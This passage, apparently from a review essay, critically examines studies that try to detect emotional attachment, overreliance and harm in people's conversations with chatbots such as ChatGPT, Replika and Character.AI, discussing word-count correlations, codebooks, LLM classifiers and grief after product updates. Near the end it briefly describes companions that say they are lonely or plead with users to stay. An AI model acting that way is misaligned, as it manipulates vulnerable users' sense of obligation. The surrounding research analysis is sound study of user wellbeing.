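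The attachment questionnaire was the Experiences in Close Relationships Scale–Short Form (ECR-SF), which has 12 statements rated from 1 to 7. Six measure anxiety (for example, "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner") and six measure avoidance (for example, "I am nervous when partners get too close to me"). Ten of the 12 mention a partner and none mentions AI, so someone in an insecure relationship could get a high anxiety score even if they felt no attachment to ChatGPT.

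Wang and colleagues used LIWC to count words in 46 categories and compared each person's averages with their two attachment scores. With that many comparisons, about two would pass the usual 5% test of significance by luck alone. They therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the results called significant. Seven categories still correlated with anxiety, and none with avoidance. Some of the results for anxiety were:

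| Words | Correlation with attachment anxiety | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, such as "love" or "hurt" | 0.31 | Yes |
| Affiliation, such as "our" or "help" | 0.30 | Yes |
| "I", "me", "my" | 0.28 | Yes |
| Future, such as "will" or "going to" | 0.28 | Yes |
| "You", "your" | 0.22 | No |
| Polite words | 0.20 | No |

Politeness is the category closest to the greetings and thanks discussed earlier. Its correlation with anxiety was no longer significant after the correction, but the two may still be related. With 105 people, an observed correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.01 to 0.38.

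Wang and colleagues analysed only messages of fewer than 20 words, to exclude pasted homework and code. That left 19,930 messages, or about 190 per person. They report a mean length of 19.4 words, which is impossible if no message is longer than 19. The figure may describe all messages before the filter, or they may have applied a different cut-off from the one they state. The filter would also remove long personal messages, such as a paragraph about a breakup, where emotional reliance should be easiest to see.

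Wang and colleagues appear to have scored each message separately and then averaged the scores. Pooling each person's messages would have made the LIWC percentages steadier. Suppose Ruth types "great", then sends a 19-word request with no emotional words. Her messages score 100% and 0%, for an average of 50%, but pooling the 20 words would give 5%. People who send many one-word reactions could therefore look more emotional than people who put the same reactions into longer messages.

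### What a correlation of 0.3 means for one person

With a correlation of 0.3, the number of emotional words people use accounts for only about 9% (0.3 squared) of the differences in their attachment anxiety.

If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of people who use more emotional words than average are also more anxious than average about partners. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so we can learn something about groups from the correlation but very little about Owen. The estimate is also imprecise, because with a sample this size the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.47.

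Survey responses alone gave a stronger result, a correlation of 0.40 between attachment anxiety and emotional engagement. Wang and colleagues measured emotional engagement with three statements about finding relief and understanding in ChatGPT and finding it easier to confide in. These statements are close to the definition of emotional reliance. About 39% of participants agreed that they found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people.

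Wang and colleagues therefore had word counts and a measure of emotional reliance for the same people, but they don't report whether the two match. Readers can't work it out from the published figures either. If anxiety correlates at 0.31 with emotional words and at 0.40 with emotional engagement, the correlation between words and engagement could mathematically be anything from about −0.75 to 0.99.

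The survey's only item about dependence was "I worry about relying too heavily on ChatGPT for tasks". It measures worry about using ChatGPT for tasks, not how much people actually rely on it for comfort. Ruth might agree with it because of her spreadsheets, while Owen might disagree because his nightly talks don't worry him. Neither anxiety nor avoidance predicted the answers, although Wang and colleagues' introduction describes anxious users as showing "increased dependence".

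What users wrote about may explain some of the differences in their words. Wang and colleagues read 100 messages from ten highly anxious users and 100 from ten highly avoidant ones. They classed 13% of the anxious users' messages as self-expression, including "Can you please love me?", compared with 7% of the avoidant users'. Homework and technical help made up 59% of the anxious users' messages and 77% of the avoidant users'.

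They argue that anxious users' language was distinctive even though most of their messages were practical. But the word counts cover every short message, so a few personal ones could account for the difference. Suppose 10% of the words in personal messages are emotional, compared with 3% in other messages. Someone whose messages are 13% personal would average 3.9% emotional words, and someone whose messages are 7% personal would average 3.5%, even if both wrote about homework in the same way. Repeating the analysis on homework messages alone would show whether anxious people phrase ordinary requests differently.

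### Depression and the word "I"

A larger study, *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason to be careful with these words. It covers 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. Participants also completed the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey of depression symptoms over the past two weeks. A score of 10 or more indicates at least moderate symptoms but is not a diagnosis. The 195 people (25%) who scored in that range made up the more depressed group.

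The depressed group used more first-person words, at 30.8 per 1,000 compared with 25.3. They also used more absolutist words (all-or-nothing terms such as "always" and "never"), at 4.3 per 1,000 compared with 3.7. These differences equal 0.29 and 0.22 standard deviations, so the two groups overlap heavily. The depressed group had a larger share of women, but adjusting for characteristics such as age and gender only reduced the gap in first-person words from 5.5 to 4.7 per 1,000.

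Sehgal and colleagues then tried to predict who was in the more depressed group from language alone, testing each model on people it had not seen. They measured success with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows how recall and the false alarm rate change together as the threshold for flagging someone moves. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

AUROC = the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not

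The best model, which used LIWC categories from users' messages, reached an AUROC of 0.591, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If each more depressed person were paired with each less depressed person (195 × 571 = 111,345 pairs), the model would put about 59% of the pairs in the right order, counting ties as half.

The model was hardly better than counting first-person words, so the other categories apparently added very little. If the counts follow bell curves with equal spread, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations gives an AUROC of about 0.58 from those counts alone.

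AUROC does not depend on where a researcher sets the threshold, but a monitoring system has to set one. At the default threshold, the model had a precision of 0.341 and a recall of 0.487, which corresponds to roughly these numbers:

| | PHQ-8 of 10 or more | PHQ-8 below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 184 | 279 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 387 | 487 |
| Total | 195 | 571 | 766 |

The model missed more than half of the people it was meant to identify, and about two-thirds of those it flagged were false alarms. Flagging people at random would have given a precision of about 25%, and using their language improved on that by only nine percentage points. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the model is too weak for screening.

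It is also unclear whether the words reflect current symptoms. The PHQ-8 covers two weeks, but the conversation histories typically covered more than a year. When Sehgal and colleagues used only conversations from the 14 days before the survey, the difference in first-person words fell to 0.15 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. If the words followed a person's mood closely, the difference should have been largest in those two weeks. But people had a median of only seven conversations in that time, and less text makes word counts noisier.

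Other word counts suggest that people with more symptoms were writing about different things. "She" and "he" words distinguished the groups better than "I" words did, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.12. In the more depressed group, 4.4% of conversations were about interpersonal problems, compared with 2.2% in the other group. ChatGPT's replies to the more depressed group also contained more pronouns, as one would expect if the difference comes partly from the topic, which both sides of a conversation share.

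### One word, several explanations

"I" words correlate with attachment anxiety in one study and with depression in another. This is a problem of discriminant validity, because a marker of attachment to an AI should correlate more strongly with that attachment than with other things. Neither study measured attachment to the AI, so we don't have a figure from either for the most important correlation, the one between "I" words and that attachment.

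The two findings might have the same cause. People who are anxious about relationships may be more depressed, and depressed people may write "I" more often. The usual way to check is a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two things are related among people who are equal on a third:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

In these studies, "I" words correlate at 0.28 with attachment anxiety and at 0.12 with depression. Neither study reports the correlation between anxiety and depression. If it is 0.4, the correlation between "I" words and anxiety is still about 0.26 after controlling for depression, so depression explains little of that link. Splitting people into two groups makes the correlation with depression look weaker than it is, but correcting for that only lowers the result to about 0.24. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different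 samples, but it suggests that "I" words reflect at least two things.

That makes "I" words harder to use as a marker of attachment to an AI. Suppose attached users tend to be more depressed, with a correlation of 0.3, and "I" words have a correlation of 0.16 with depression. Even if "I" words had no other connection with attachment, the two would have a correlation of about 0.05. In a sample of 10,000 users, that would be clearly distinguishable from zero, and a company could truthfully report that "I" words significantly predict attachment. A system built on this finding would mostly be a weak detector of depression.

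Some people also use "I" more for reasons unrelated to mood. One user might write "I need a formula that adds up column B", while another with the same problem writes "sum column B". Someone who treats the chat box like a search engine will use few pronouns no matter how attached they are to the AI.

### Three measures of companionship on Character.AI

Other researchers have studied people's reasons for using a chatbot. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Of these, 237 donated 4,664 chat sessions containing 464,687 messages. (Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which reports the study's publication in *Nature Human Behaviour*, gives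 244 donors, but the journal's supplement confirms 237.)

Zhang and colleagues measured companionship in three ways and compared each with well-being, which they scored from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Companionship found | Link with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose, chosen from a list | 11.8% of participants | −0.48 |
| Relationship, described in the user's own words | 51.0% of participants | −0.32 |
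| Content of donated chats | 92.9% of donors, in at least one session | −0.27 |

All three links are negative and statistically significant, but their sizes are not directly comparable. The first two numbers compare people who met the definition with people who did not, while the third is based on the share of a person's sessions that were about companionship.

The 11.8% and 92.9% figures were quoted earlier as a sign that people under-report companionship. The participants were Character.AI users rather than a sample of students, and much of the gap comes from how Zhang and colleagues asked about companionship and counted it.

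According to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the list of purposes did not include the word "companionship". To report it, participants had to choose "Social/Relational", which also covered using chatbots to strengthen relationships with other people, over options such as entertainment. Someone who mostly plays but also confides in a character could pick only one purpose. The request for a description gave "friend", "system", "partner" and "tool" as examples. Two of these would count as companionship, so a participant who copied one at random would have a 50% chance of giving an answer that counted.

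Donors could easily meet the chat measure because it required only one session labeled as companionship, and they gave an average of about 20 sessions each. If each session had only a 12.5% chance of receiving that label, about 93% of people with 20 sessions would have at least one. Zhang and colleagues also report that 47.8% of donors who did not choose companionship as their main purpose had at least one such session. This is hard to reconcile with the 92.9% figure for all donors, since both could be true only if at least 86% of donors had chosen companionship.

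Role-play makes the label harder to interpret. One language model summarised each session, and another sorted the summary into productivity, entertainment, relational use or curiosity. A love scene with an anime character could reasonably count as either entertainment or relational use. One of the supplement's examples of emotional support describes a user who wants the strength "to carry on their legacy" during "an ongoing conflict", which sounds more like a fantasy character's situation than the user's own. Human annotators agreed with 93% of the classifications, but they may have been more lenient because they were checking the model's answers rather than labelling sessions from scratch.

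The survey figures also show how well relationship words match a stated purpose. Among people who did not choose companionship as their main purpose, 46.8% still described the relationship in companionship terms. The overall figure was 51.0%, which implies that about 82% of those who did choose companionship used such terms. Words like "friend" and "partner" would therefore identify most people who say they mainly want companionship, but only 19% of the people who used those words gave it as their main purpose. The survey question suggested some of these words, so they may be even less informative in role-play.

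Some of the findings about well-being depend on how Zhang and colleagues measured companionship. Among people who chose companionship as their main purpose, those who used chatbots more intensively or disclosed more had lower well-being relative to other users. Neither pattern was statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from descriptions. In the chat data, the pattern for intensity did not clearly appear either, and the model for disclosure could not produce an estimate.

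The well-being scale also includes statements about loneliness, social support and belonging, so people who turn to Character.AI because they are lonely will score lower on it for that reason alone. In models that adjusted for how many friends and relatives people could confide in, but not for how intensively they used chatbots, the links for the two survey measures weakened to −0.22 and −0.14, while the link for chat content stayed at −0.27.

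Donors may not represent the rest of the sample. They disclosed more to chatbots but reported lower well-being and less intensive use. (The supplement's text says donors used chatbots more intensively, but its table shows the opposite.) Zhang and colleagues used age, gender, relationship status and length of experience with the app to adjust for who donated, but left out intensity, disclosure and well-being, all of which predicted donation.

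The intensity scale item "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available" comes close to measuring a bond. The average answer was 5.0 out of 7, which means many participants agreed at least slightly. Zhang and colleagues combined this item with others about time spent, daily routine and pride, and they don't report how answers to this item relate to what people wrote in their chats.

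### A goodbye that takes time

The closest test uses a behaviour instead of a word count. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,996 British adults to warmer or colder versions of the same language model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each Friday, they rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" from 0 to 100. After the last session, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI or leave.

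Forty-four per cent chose to say goodbye. Their average sadness was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left without doing so. This is much better evidence that farewells can reflect a bond than the counts of "bye" and "gtg" discussed earlier, because these participants knew the goodbye was final and gave up time for it.

Kirk and colleagues considered whether the goodbyes were just good manners. If they were, people should say goodbye about as often after one session as after a month. In a separate group who talked to the AI only once, the odds of a goodbye were half as high. If 44% of people said goodbye after a month, about 28% did after one session. So manners may explain a good part of the goodbyes, but probably not all. But Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one session or a month, and people may feel that a month of conversations calls for a more polite ending.

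People who used the warmer versions were about six points sadder at separation than people who used the colder ones, but they were not clearly more likely to say goodbye. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, and 15.8% of them felt worse afterwards. Some of them may have been trying to get a friendlier response. Saying goodbye can therefore go with attachment, but it is not a pure measure of it.

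Kirk and colleagues report whether people chose to say goodbye, not how they phrased their messages during the month, so their results don't show whether the participants who greeted the AI every morning, gave it a name or apologised for a missed session were the ones who felt sad when it ended.

### The missing test

No published study seems to have compared users' greetings, use of names and apologies with their scores on a scale of attachment to the AI while controlling for hours of use, loneliness and general politeness. Phang and colleagues came closest with real conversations. They compared emotional language with calling ChatGPT a friend, but they relied on single survey questions and had none of those controls.

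Researchers already have several scales. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) has separate sections on attachment and withdrawal, and includes the statement "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me", which matches one of Ainsworth's criteria.

*Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) covers distress at losing the AI and guilt about neglecting it. A test of whether users' apologies to the AI match their self-reports should leave out the guilt items. Someone who writes "sorry I haven't talked to you all week" has nearly answered those items already, so part of the match would come from measuring the same thing twice.

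The scale needs checking too. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, feeling dependent had a correlation of 0.44 both with agreeing that "AI chatbots are exciting" and with agreeing that one relies on them too much. If enthusiasm can register as dependence on a questionnaire, a marker could match the questionnaire by detecting enthusiasm.

With a suitable scale, the main analysis would be a regression, which estimates how attachment varies with each factor while holding the others constant:

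attachment = b₀ + b₁(marker) + b₂(hours of use) + b₃(loneliness) + b₄(general politeness) + error

The marker is useful if b₁ is clearly above zero and adding the marker noticeably improves predictions for people who weren't in the data used to fit the model. Depression and attachment style also belong in the equation, given the results for "I" words.

Hours of use and loneliness are fairly easy to measure with timestamps and an existing questionnaire. General politeness is harder to measure because researchers need writing from outside the conversations with the assistant. They could ask participants to write a short message to a stranger, such as a request to a landlord. They could also use each person's first few weeks with the assistant as a baseline for habits such as daily greetings.

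Controlling for hours of use could also hide a real effect. If attachment makes Owen talk to his assistant for longer, and longer conversations give him more chances to say he missed it, holding hours constant removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. They should report the results with and without that control. A marker that works only without it may add no information beyond hours of use.

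The study would need about 780 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. Wang and colleagues' 105 histories were enough only for correlations of about 0.27 or more, even before correcting for multiple tests. Studying rare markers would take a larger sample. For example, if 4% of users name their assistant, a sample as large as Sehgal and colleagues' would include only about 31 who do. Researchers could recruit extra people from companion apps, but they would then have to recalculate precision for ordinary users, among whom attachment is less common.

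In a follow-up, researchers could test the markers' criterion validity by asking the same participants how they felt when a company retired a model. If those who had apologised for their absences were more upset than equally lonely and polite users who used the AI as much but had not apologised, the apologies would provide information that the other measures missed.

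## Can reliance language be told apart from harm?

Even a marker that passed all of these tests would show only that a user was attached to an AI, not that the attachment was harmful. To find out whether it was, researchers have to measure reliance and harm separately and then check whether they occur together.

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues set out to tell reliance language apart from harm. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks is a codebook with two lists. One has 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as claiming that only the AI understands. The other has 35 relational harms, from sadness to divorce. Because the lists are separate, researchers can find reliance without harm or harm without reliance. If the codebook had defined overreliance as reliance that hurts the user, every overreliant user would count as harmed, whatever the data showed.

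The behaviours come from 44 studies of chatbots and the harms from 69 studies of relationships, including friendships, romances and therapy between people. A harm counts only if it has some link to the AI. If a user tells a chatbot about a miserable week at work, that isn't coded as a harm, but misery caused by the chatbot is.

### The conversations

The chats came from people surveyed for *How AI Companionship Develops*, who received $5 for the survey and another $15 for sharing their Replika or Character.AI history. Nguyen and colleagues excluded people who had sent only screenshots, then removed 41 transcripts that contained only role-play. That left 114 transcripts from 110 adults.

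Five of the researchers coded the transcripts, with three to five reading each one, and they kept the codes that a majority supported. Before they discussed their disagreements, the median Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the reliance codes and 0.78 for the harm codes. Only two codes, distress after a conflict with the AI and compulsively returning to it, fell below 0.60. This is good agreement for such subtle judgements, though the coders had practised together and outsiders might agree less.

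At least one reliance code appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of the 12,726 user messages. Harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). Five transcripts contained 60.7% of the messages with reliance codes, and the top two contained 43%, so totals across the whole collection mostly describe a handful of people.

Only 63 donors' files had usable timestamps, and half of those histories covered a few hours at most. A coder can't tell from a history that short whether someone keeps returning compulsively. These short spans are hard to reconcile with *How AI Companionship Develops*, which reports that 139 of the 167 people who shared chats had records covering more than a month.

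### Is telling a chatbot about your life overreliance?

Five of the 14 behaviours account for about 90% of the reliance codes:

| Behaviour | Paraphrased example | Times coded | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | Says their parents' fighting has been hard on them | 608 | 35 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | Asks about its life as a spy and offers to listen | 457 | 58 |
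| Trusts its personal advice | Asks whether to end a relationship, trusting its judgement | 201 | 22 |
| Depends on it emotionally | Says it calms them down | 178 | 16 |
| Defers to it on emotional matters | Asks whether they are overthinking a worry about a partner | 87 | 13 |

The most common code, sharing private life, doesn't fit the definition of overreliance. Telling a chatbot about a hard week isn't compulsive or exclusive, and it doesn't damage the user's autonomy. Nearly everyone who turns to an AI for comfort has to share something about their private life.

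Treating the AI as a genuine companion fits better in the codebook because it suggests a bond. But a bond isn't overreliance either, and the example about the spy could easily be a game. The code for emotional dependence has the same problem, since its definition is close to the paper's definition of ordinary emotional reliance.

Nguyen and colleagues anticipate some of this by calling the codes "relevant to" overreliance. They argue that behaviours such as disclosure become informative when they recur alongside others, such as exclusivity or distress. This is a good reason to record disclosure, because otherwise nobody could test whether the combination is worse than disclosure alone. Their argument also means that 63.2% is not the share of conversations that show overreliance.

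Their table allows a rough estimate using a stricter standard. Four behaviours appear to match the definition: deferring to the AI (13 transcripts), claiming that it is uniquely understanding or irreplaceable (5), feeling less need to talk to other people (5) and returning compulsively (1). These appear in 13 to 24 transcripts (11% to 21%), depending on how much they overlap. Even this may be an overestimate, since people often ask friends whether they are overthinking something.

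### Can language models find these behaviours?

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could apply the reliance codes. They used three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7, which they could run on their own computers without sending intimate conversations to an outside company. Each test set had one positive message for every four negatives, and half the negatives showed some other reliance behaviour, to make the task harder. A detector was considered satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 for the behaviour and averaged at least 0.80 across positives and negatives. A detector that flagged every message would have an F1 of 0.33 for the behaviour.

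By this standard, the models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours. Some results are strong and are based on a reasonable number of people. The best F1 was 0.91 for trust in the AI's advice, which appeared in 22 transcripts, and 0.93 for deference.

Treating the AI as a companion was the hardest of the 12 behaviours to detect, with a best F1 of exactly 0.70. The researchers tried 24 set-ups for each behaviour, combining different models, prompts and voting methods, and only one reached the threshold here. Because it was the best of 24 results on the same data, some of its advantage is probably luck. The set-up's precision was 63%, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. That share would be higher in ordinary conversations, where fewer than one message in five shows the behaviour. The researchers suggest that affection and concern for an AI look much like everyday social language, a problem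 that also affected greetings and thanks.

Three of the most impressive scores rest on very few people:

| Behaviour | Best F1 | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Fears losing the AI, or grieves over changes to it | 0.96 | 2 |
| Describes the AI as part of who they are | 0.91 | 3 |
| Feels less alone because of it | 1.00 | 4 |

The perfect score looks especially unreliable. Coders found seven messages about feeling less alone, but several set-ups had a recall of exactly 50%, which is impossible with seven cases. The test must have used fewer, perhaps only two. The score for fear of loss shows that a model can recognise how two particular people express it, but is weak evidence that the model would recognise it in other people's messages.

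None of the set-ups detected any cases of the two remaining behaviours, feeling less need for other people and returning compulsively. Coders had found only five examples of the first and one of the second. These behaviours are among the clearest signs of overreliance in the codebook, and presumably the ones a company would most want to detect.

### Which behaviours came with harm?

The 12 transcripts with harm came from 12 different people, and the coders recorded 117 harms in them. Negative emotions were the most common (37), followed by dependency (19) and anger (14).

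Some cases are easy to recognise as harm. One man told his Replika that his wife of 20 years had cheated on him, and it responded by asking his name. He was already heartbroken, and now he felt that it wasn't listening. A woman who treated her companion as a romantic partner felt guilty for not making enough time for it, and at other times worried that it no longer cared whether she came back.

Other cases look more like help. To illustrate dependency, Nguyen and colleagues describe a user who thanked her chatbot for the relief that talking to it had brought, and a man who planned to come back after getting useful advice. One of their examples of negative emotion is a woman who realised, after talking to her chatbot, that she shouldn't have made fun of her boyfriend's interests. Most people would call that good advice if a friend had prompted the same thought.

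The two lists also overlap. The harms include dependency and attachment, and the dependency code covers relying on the AI for emotional support, which is almost the same as what the reliance code for emotional dependence covers. A single message can therefore count as both the behaviour and its consequence. When it does, the two occur together by definition, so we can't learn from their co-occurrence whether reliance does damage.

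Nguyen and colleagues report how often each common behaviour occurred with a harm. Dividing by how often they coded the behaviour, and then leaving out dependency, gives a fairer comparison:

| Behaviour | Pairings with a harm | Per 100 times coded | Per 100, without dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine companion | 27 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Shares private life | 26 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Emotional dependence | 25 | 14.0 | 7.9 |
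| Trust in advice | 21 | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| Emotional deference | 20 | 23.0 | 16.1 |

Treating the AI as a companion ranks first by raw count but near the bottom by rate. Letting the AI judge one's feelings has a notably high rate even without dependency. In one such case, a woman told her chatbot she would hold it responsible if she broke up with her boyfriend and everything went badly.

This is a good lead for further research, but the numbers are tiny. The last figure for deference comes from 14 pairings, and one sad message can produce two of them because sadness has its own code and also counts under the code for negative emotions. Four of the 12 people supply most of the examples in the paper, so the pattern may largely reflect how a few users talk.

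The separate lists were supposed to make it possible to test whether harm is more common in transcripts with reliance codes than in those without, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report the result. If reliance and harm were unrelated, seven or eight of the 12 harm transcripts would contain a reliance code, because 63% of all transcripts do. The probability that all 12 would contain one by chance is about 0.3%. Even if all 12 did, transcript length might explain it, because transcripts with reliance codes averaged about 127 user messages and the others about 85.

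The researchers conclude from a close reading of the 12 cases that reliance becomes more worrying when it combines with dependency, deference, distress or a lack of other support. This is plausible, but to test it they would also need to look for the same combinations in conversations where nothing went wrong. They acknowledge that their data can't show that the behaviours cause harm or reliably predict it.

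### The donors had already answered the questions

The people who gave these chats had also rated their attachment to their companions. The survey in *How AI Companionship Develops* covered how intense the relationship was, how much the companion dominated their thoughts, whether they felt an urge to use it more and more, and whether they would be restless without it. Nguyen and colleagues mention the survey but don't report comparing people's answers with their own codes for the chats.

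This is a missed opportunity because the comparison would come close to the test described as lacking in the previous section. A sample of 110 is too small to detect weak correlations, but it could show, for example, whether people who share their private lives with an AI companion are much more restless without it than people who don't.

The survey answers would also need careful interpretation. After the survey, 110 of the participants began weekly chats with a new chatbot that had no particular persona. Their ratings of their own companions strongly predicted their ratings of the new one, and the two sets of ratings began to converge from the third week. Some people may therefore give high ratings to any chatbot they talk to regularly, which doesn't fit very well with Ainsworth's idea of a bond with one irreplaceable figure.

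### Grief after an update

A better test of a bond would use an event that users did not choose, such as a company changing its product. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika removed erotic role-play and began to answer sexual advances with "let's change the subject" (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). Moderators of a Reddit forum for users posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

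The later study by De Freitas's team compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after this update with posts around ChatGPT's move to GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum, Boles reports. Any unpopular update would make posts more negative, so the content of the complaints is more informative. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", though using these words doesn't amount to a diagnosis.

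*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) also describes a survey on whether users were grieving or just disappointed. Replika users imagined losing their companion, a favourite app, a car, a game character and several other things. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing the companion as by losing the rest, but to mourn it more than any other technology and less than only a pet. Disappointment and mourning would be hard to separate by counting negative words, so the survey is useful evidence that some users' attachment is more than enthusiasm for a product.

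When users grieve after a company updates an AI product, their grief shows that the company was able to hurt them by changing it, but not whether their attachment had made them better or worse off before the update. People mourn pets because they loved them, and they don't usually conclude that keeping a dog was a mistake.

The people studied were also unusual. The 2024 paper's survey on closeness had 101 respondents, all volunteers from Reddit forums about Replika. The grief studies don't include users' earlier chats, so we don't know whether those who mourned were the ones who had been writing "I missed you".

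### What teenagers tell Reddit

Trying to stop is another sign that doesn't depend on what users write to the chatbot. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) interpreted the 318 posts mentioned earlier, from 291 accounts, as showing all six components of addiction. They searched a Character.AI users' forum for words such as "addict", "attach", "obsess" and "quit". They then used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to be by people aged 13 to 17, and checked its selection by hand.

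Even in posts chosen this way, each sign of trouble appeared in a minority:

| What the post describes | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration at being unable to stop or cut down | 60 | 18.9% |
| Attachment to a character | 43 | 13.5% |
| Putting the app ahead of everything else | 40 | 12.6% |
| Asking how to quit | 36 | 11% |
| Using less after making friends or starting a relationship | 18 | 5.7% |
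| Quitting and then going back | 15 | 4.7% |

These percentages are weak evidence about teenagers in general, and they may be too low even for the people who posted, because a teenager who has relapsed may not mention it. One researcher applied the final codes, so there is no measure of agreement between coders.

The posts are most valuable for their accounts of harm, which chats usually lack. Teenagers described skipping classes, losing sleep, giving up drawing and ignoring the friend who had introduced them to the app. One reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. Nguyen and colleagues found one message about returning compulsively among 12,726 sent to companions. The two groups differ in age and in how researchers selected them, but a gap this wide probably also reflects whom people were writing to.

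People take part in a relationship with a chatbot when they message it, and step back to judge that relationship when they write about it on a forum. A user might tell his assistant "good night, talk tomorrow" and then ask on Reddit how to stop talking to it every night. He has little reason to raise this with the assistant, and if he is ashamed of the habit, the forum may be the only place he mentions it. A monitoring system that read only his chats would detect his affection but not his trouble stopping.

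Forum posts have their own distortions. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, studied 2,428 posts from two forums, including r/ChatbotAddiction. They point out that anonymity probably makes people more candid, but that a forum's habits also shape which worries people express and how. On a forum with "addiction" in its name, a newcomer will soon learn to call going back to the app a relapse, but might describe the same evening to the chatbot as catching up.

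A classifier trained on forum posts would learn how people describe dependence to other people, which may be of little use for recognising it in messages to an AI. The Drexel team also paraphrased every quotation to protect the teenagers' identities, so readers can't study the original phrasing. To learn how the two kinds of writing relate, researchers would need forum posts and AI messages from the same people.

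Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are reading court documents from cases of alleged harm and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users. The court cases involve serious outcomes, which the donated chats mostly lack. But they include only conversations that ended badly, and many similar conversations may have ended well.

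### The case for benign attachment

Attachment between people is usually good, because having someone dependable to turn to makes it easier to cope with stress and take risks. If a chatbot can provide some of that support, then affectionate messages, nightly visits and sadness at separation may all be signs that it is helping. A safety system that treated them as evidence of harm would be most likely to interfere with the users who benefit most.

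Experiments have found that AI companions can benefit users. According to De Freitas, talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard explained much of the effect. In a six-week study, students given a companion designed for wellbeing felt better and more connected to their university than students without one. The increased connection matters more here, because a harmful attachment would be expected to pull people away from others. In another study, 3% of Replika users said that the app had helped to prevent them from killing themselves. These are self-reports, but if even some of them are accurate, the benefit is very large.

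Teenagers describe benefits too. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a larger study of 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers, found accounts of comfort, exploring identity and rehearsing relationships, as well as dependence and disrupted schoolwork. Users could feel guilt or grief even when they knew the AI was artificial, so these feelings don't necessarily mean they were confused about what they were talking to.

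Defenders of companions can also argue that some users may have no better alternative. One woman in the donated chats was sad to be venting to an AI because she felt she had nobody else. The codebook counts her sadness as a harm, but taking away the chatbot wouldn't give her anyone else to talk to. Nguyen and colleagues warn that labels such as overreliance can carry assumptions about how people ought to find support.

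The evidence on the other side mostly concerns longer periods. The relief from loneliness recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. Texting an AI companion every day also reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person did, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This is a reason not to assume that a comforting habit stays harmless, but it does not prove that companions isolate people. Most of the original participants had dropped out, and someone whose friends move away may both see fewer people and talk more to an AI.

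Both sides could be right about different users, or about the same user at different times. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that attachment to an AI is harmful in itself, so affectionate wording can't be used to measure harm. There is much weaker evidence that such attachments are good for people over years.

### Comfort and obligation

De Freitas distinguishes people's motives for seeking comfort from their motives for giving it, which might help to tell reliance language apart from harm. A companion that says it is lonely, or pleads with the user to stay, appeals to the motives for giving comfort. Leaving then means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning something that seems to need the user. He predicts that feeling responsible for the AI will be linked to withdrawing from other people, even among users who are equally attached to it.

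If De Freitas is right, users who apologize for neglecting the assistant should be more likely to withdraw from other people than users who express affection for it. That would give some of the markers a new use, but nobody seems to have tested it yet. "I missed you" and "talking to you helps" are about what the user gets from the assistant, while "Sorry I haven't talked to you all week", the invented message that was hardest to explain away earlier, is about what the user owes it. The woman who felt guilty for not making enough time for her companion wrote almost the same thing, and the coders recorded it as distress. Researchers would first have to rule out that users were only being polite or that the companion had prompted the apology.

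## What privacy limits apply?

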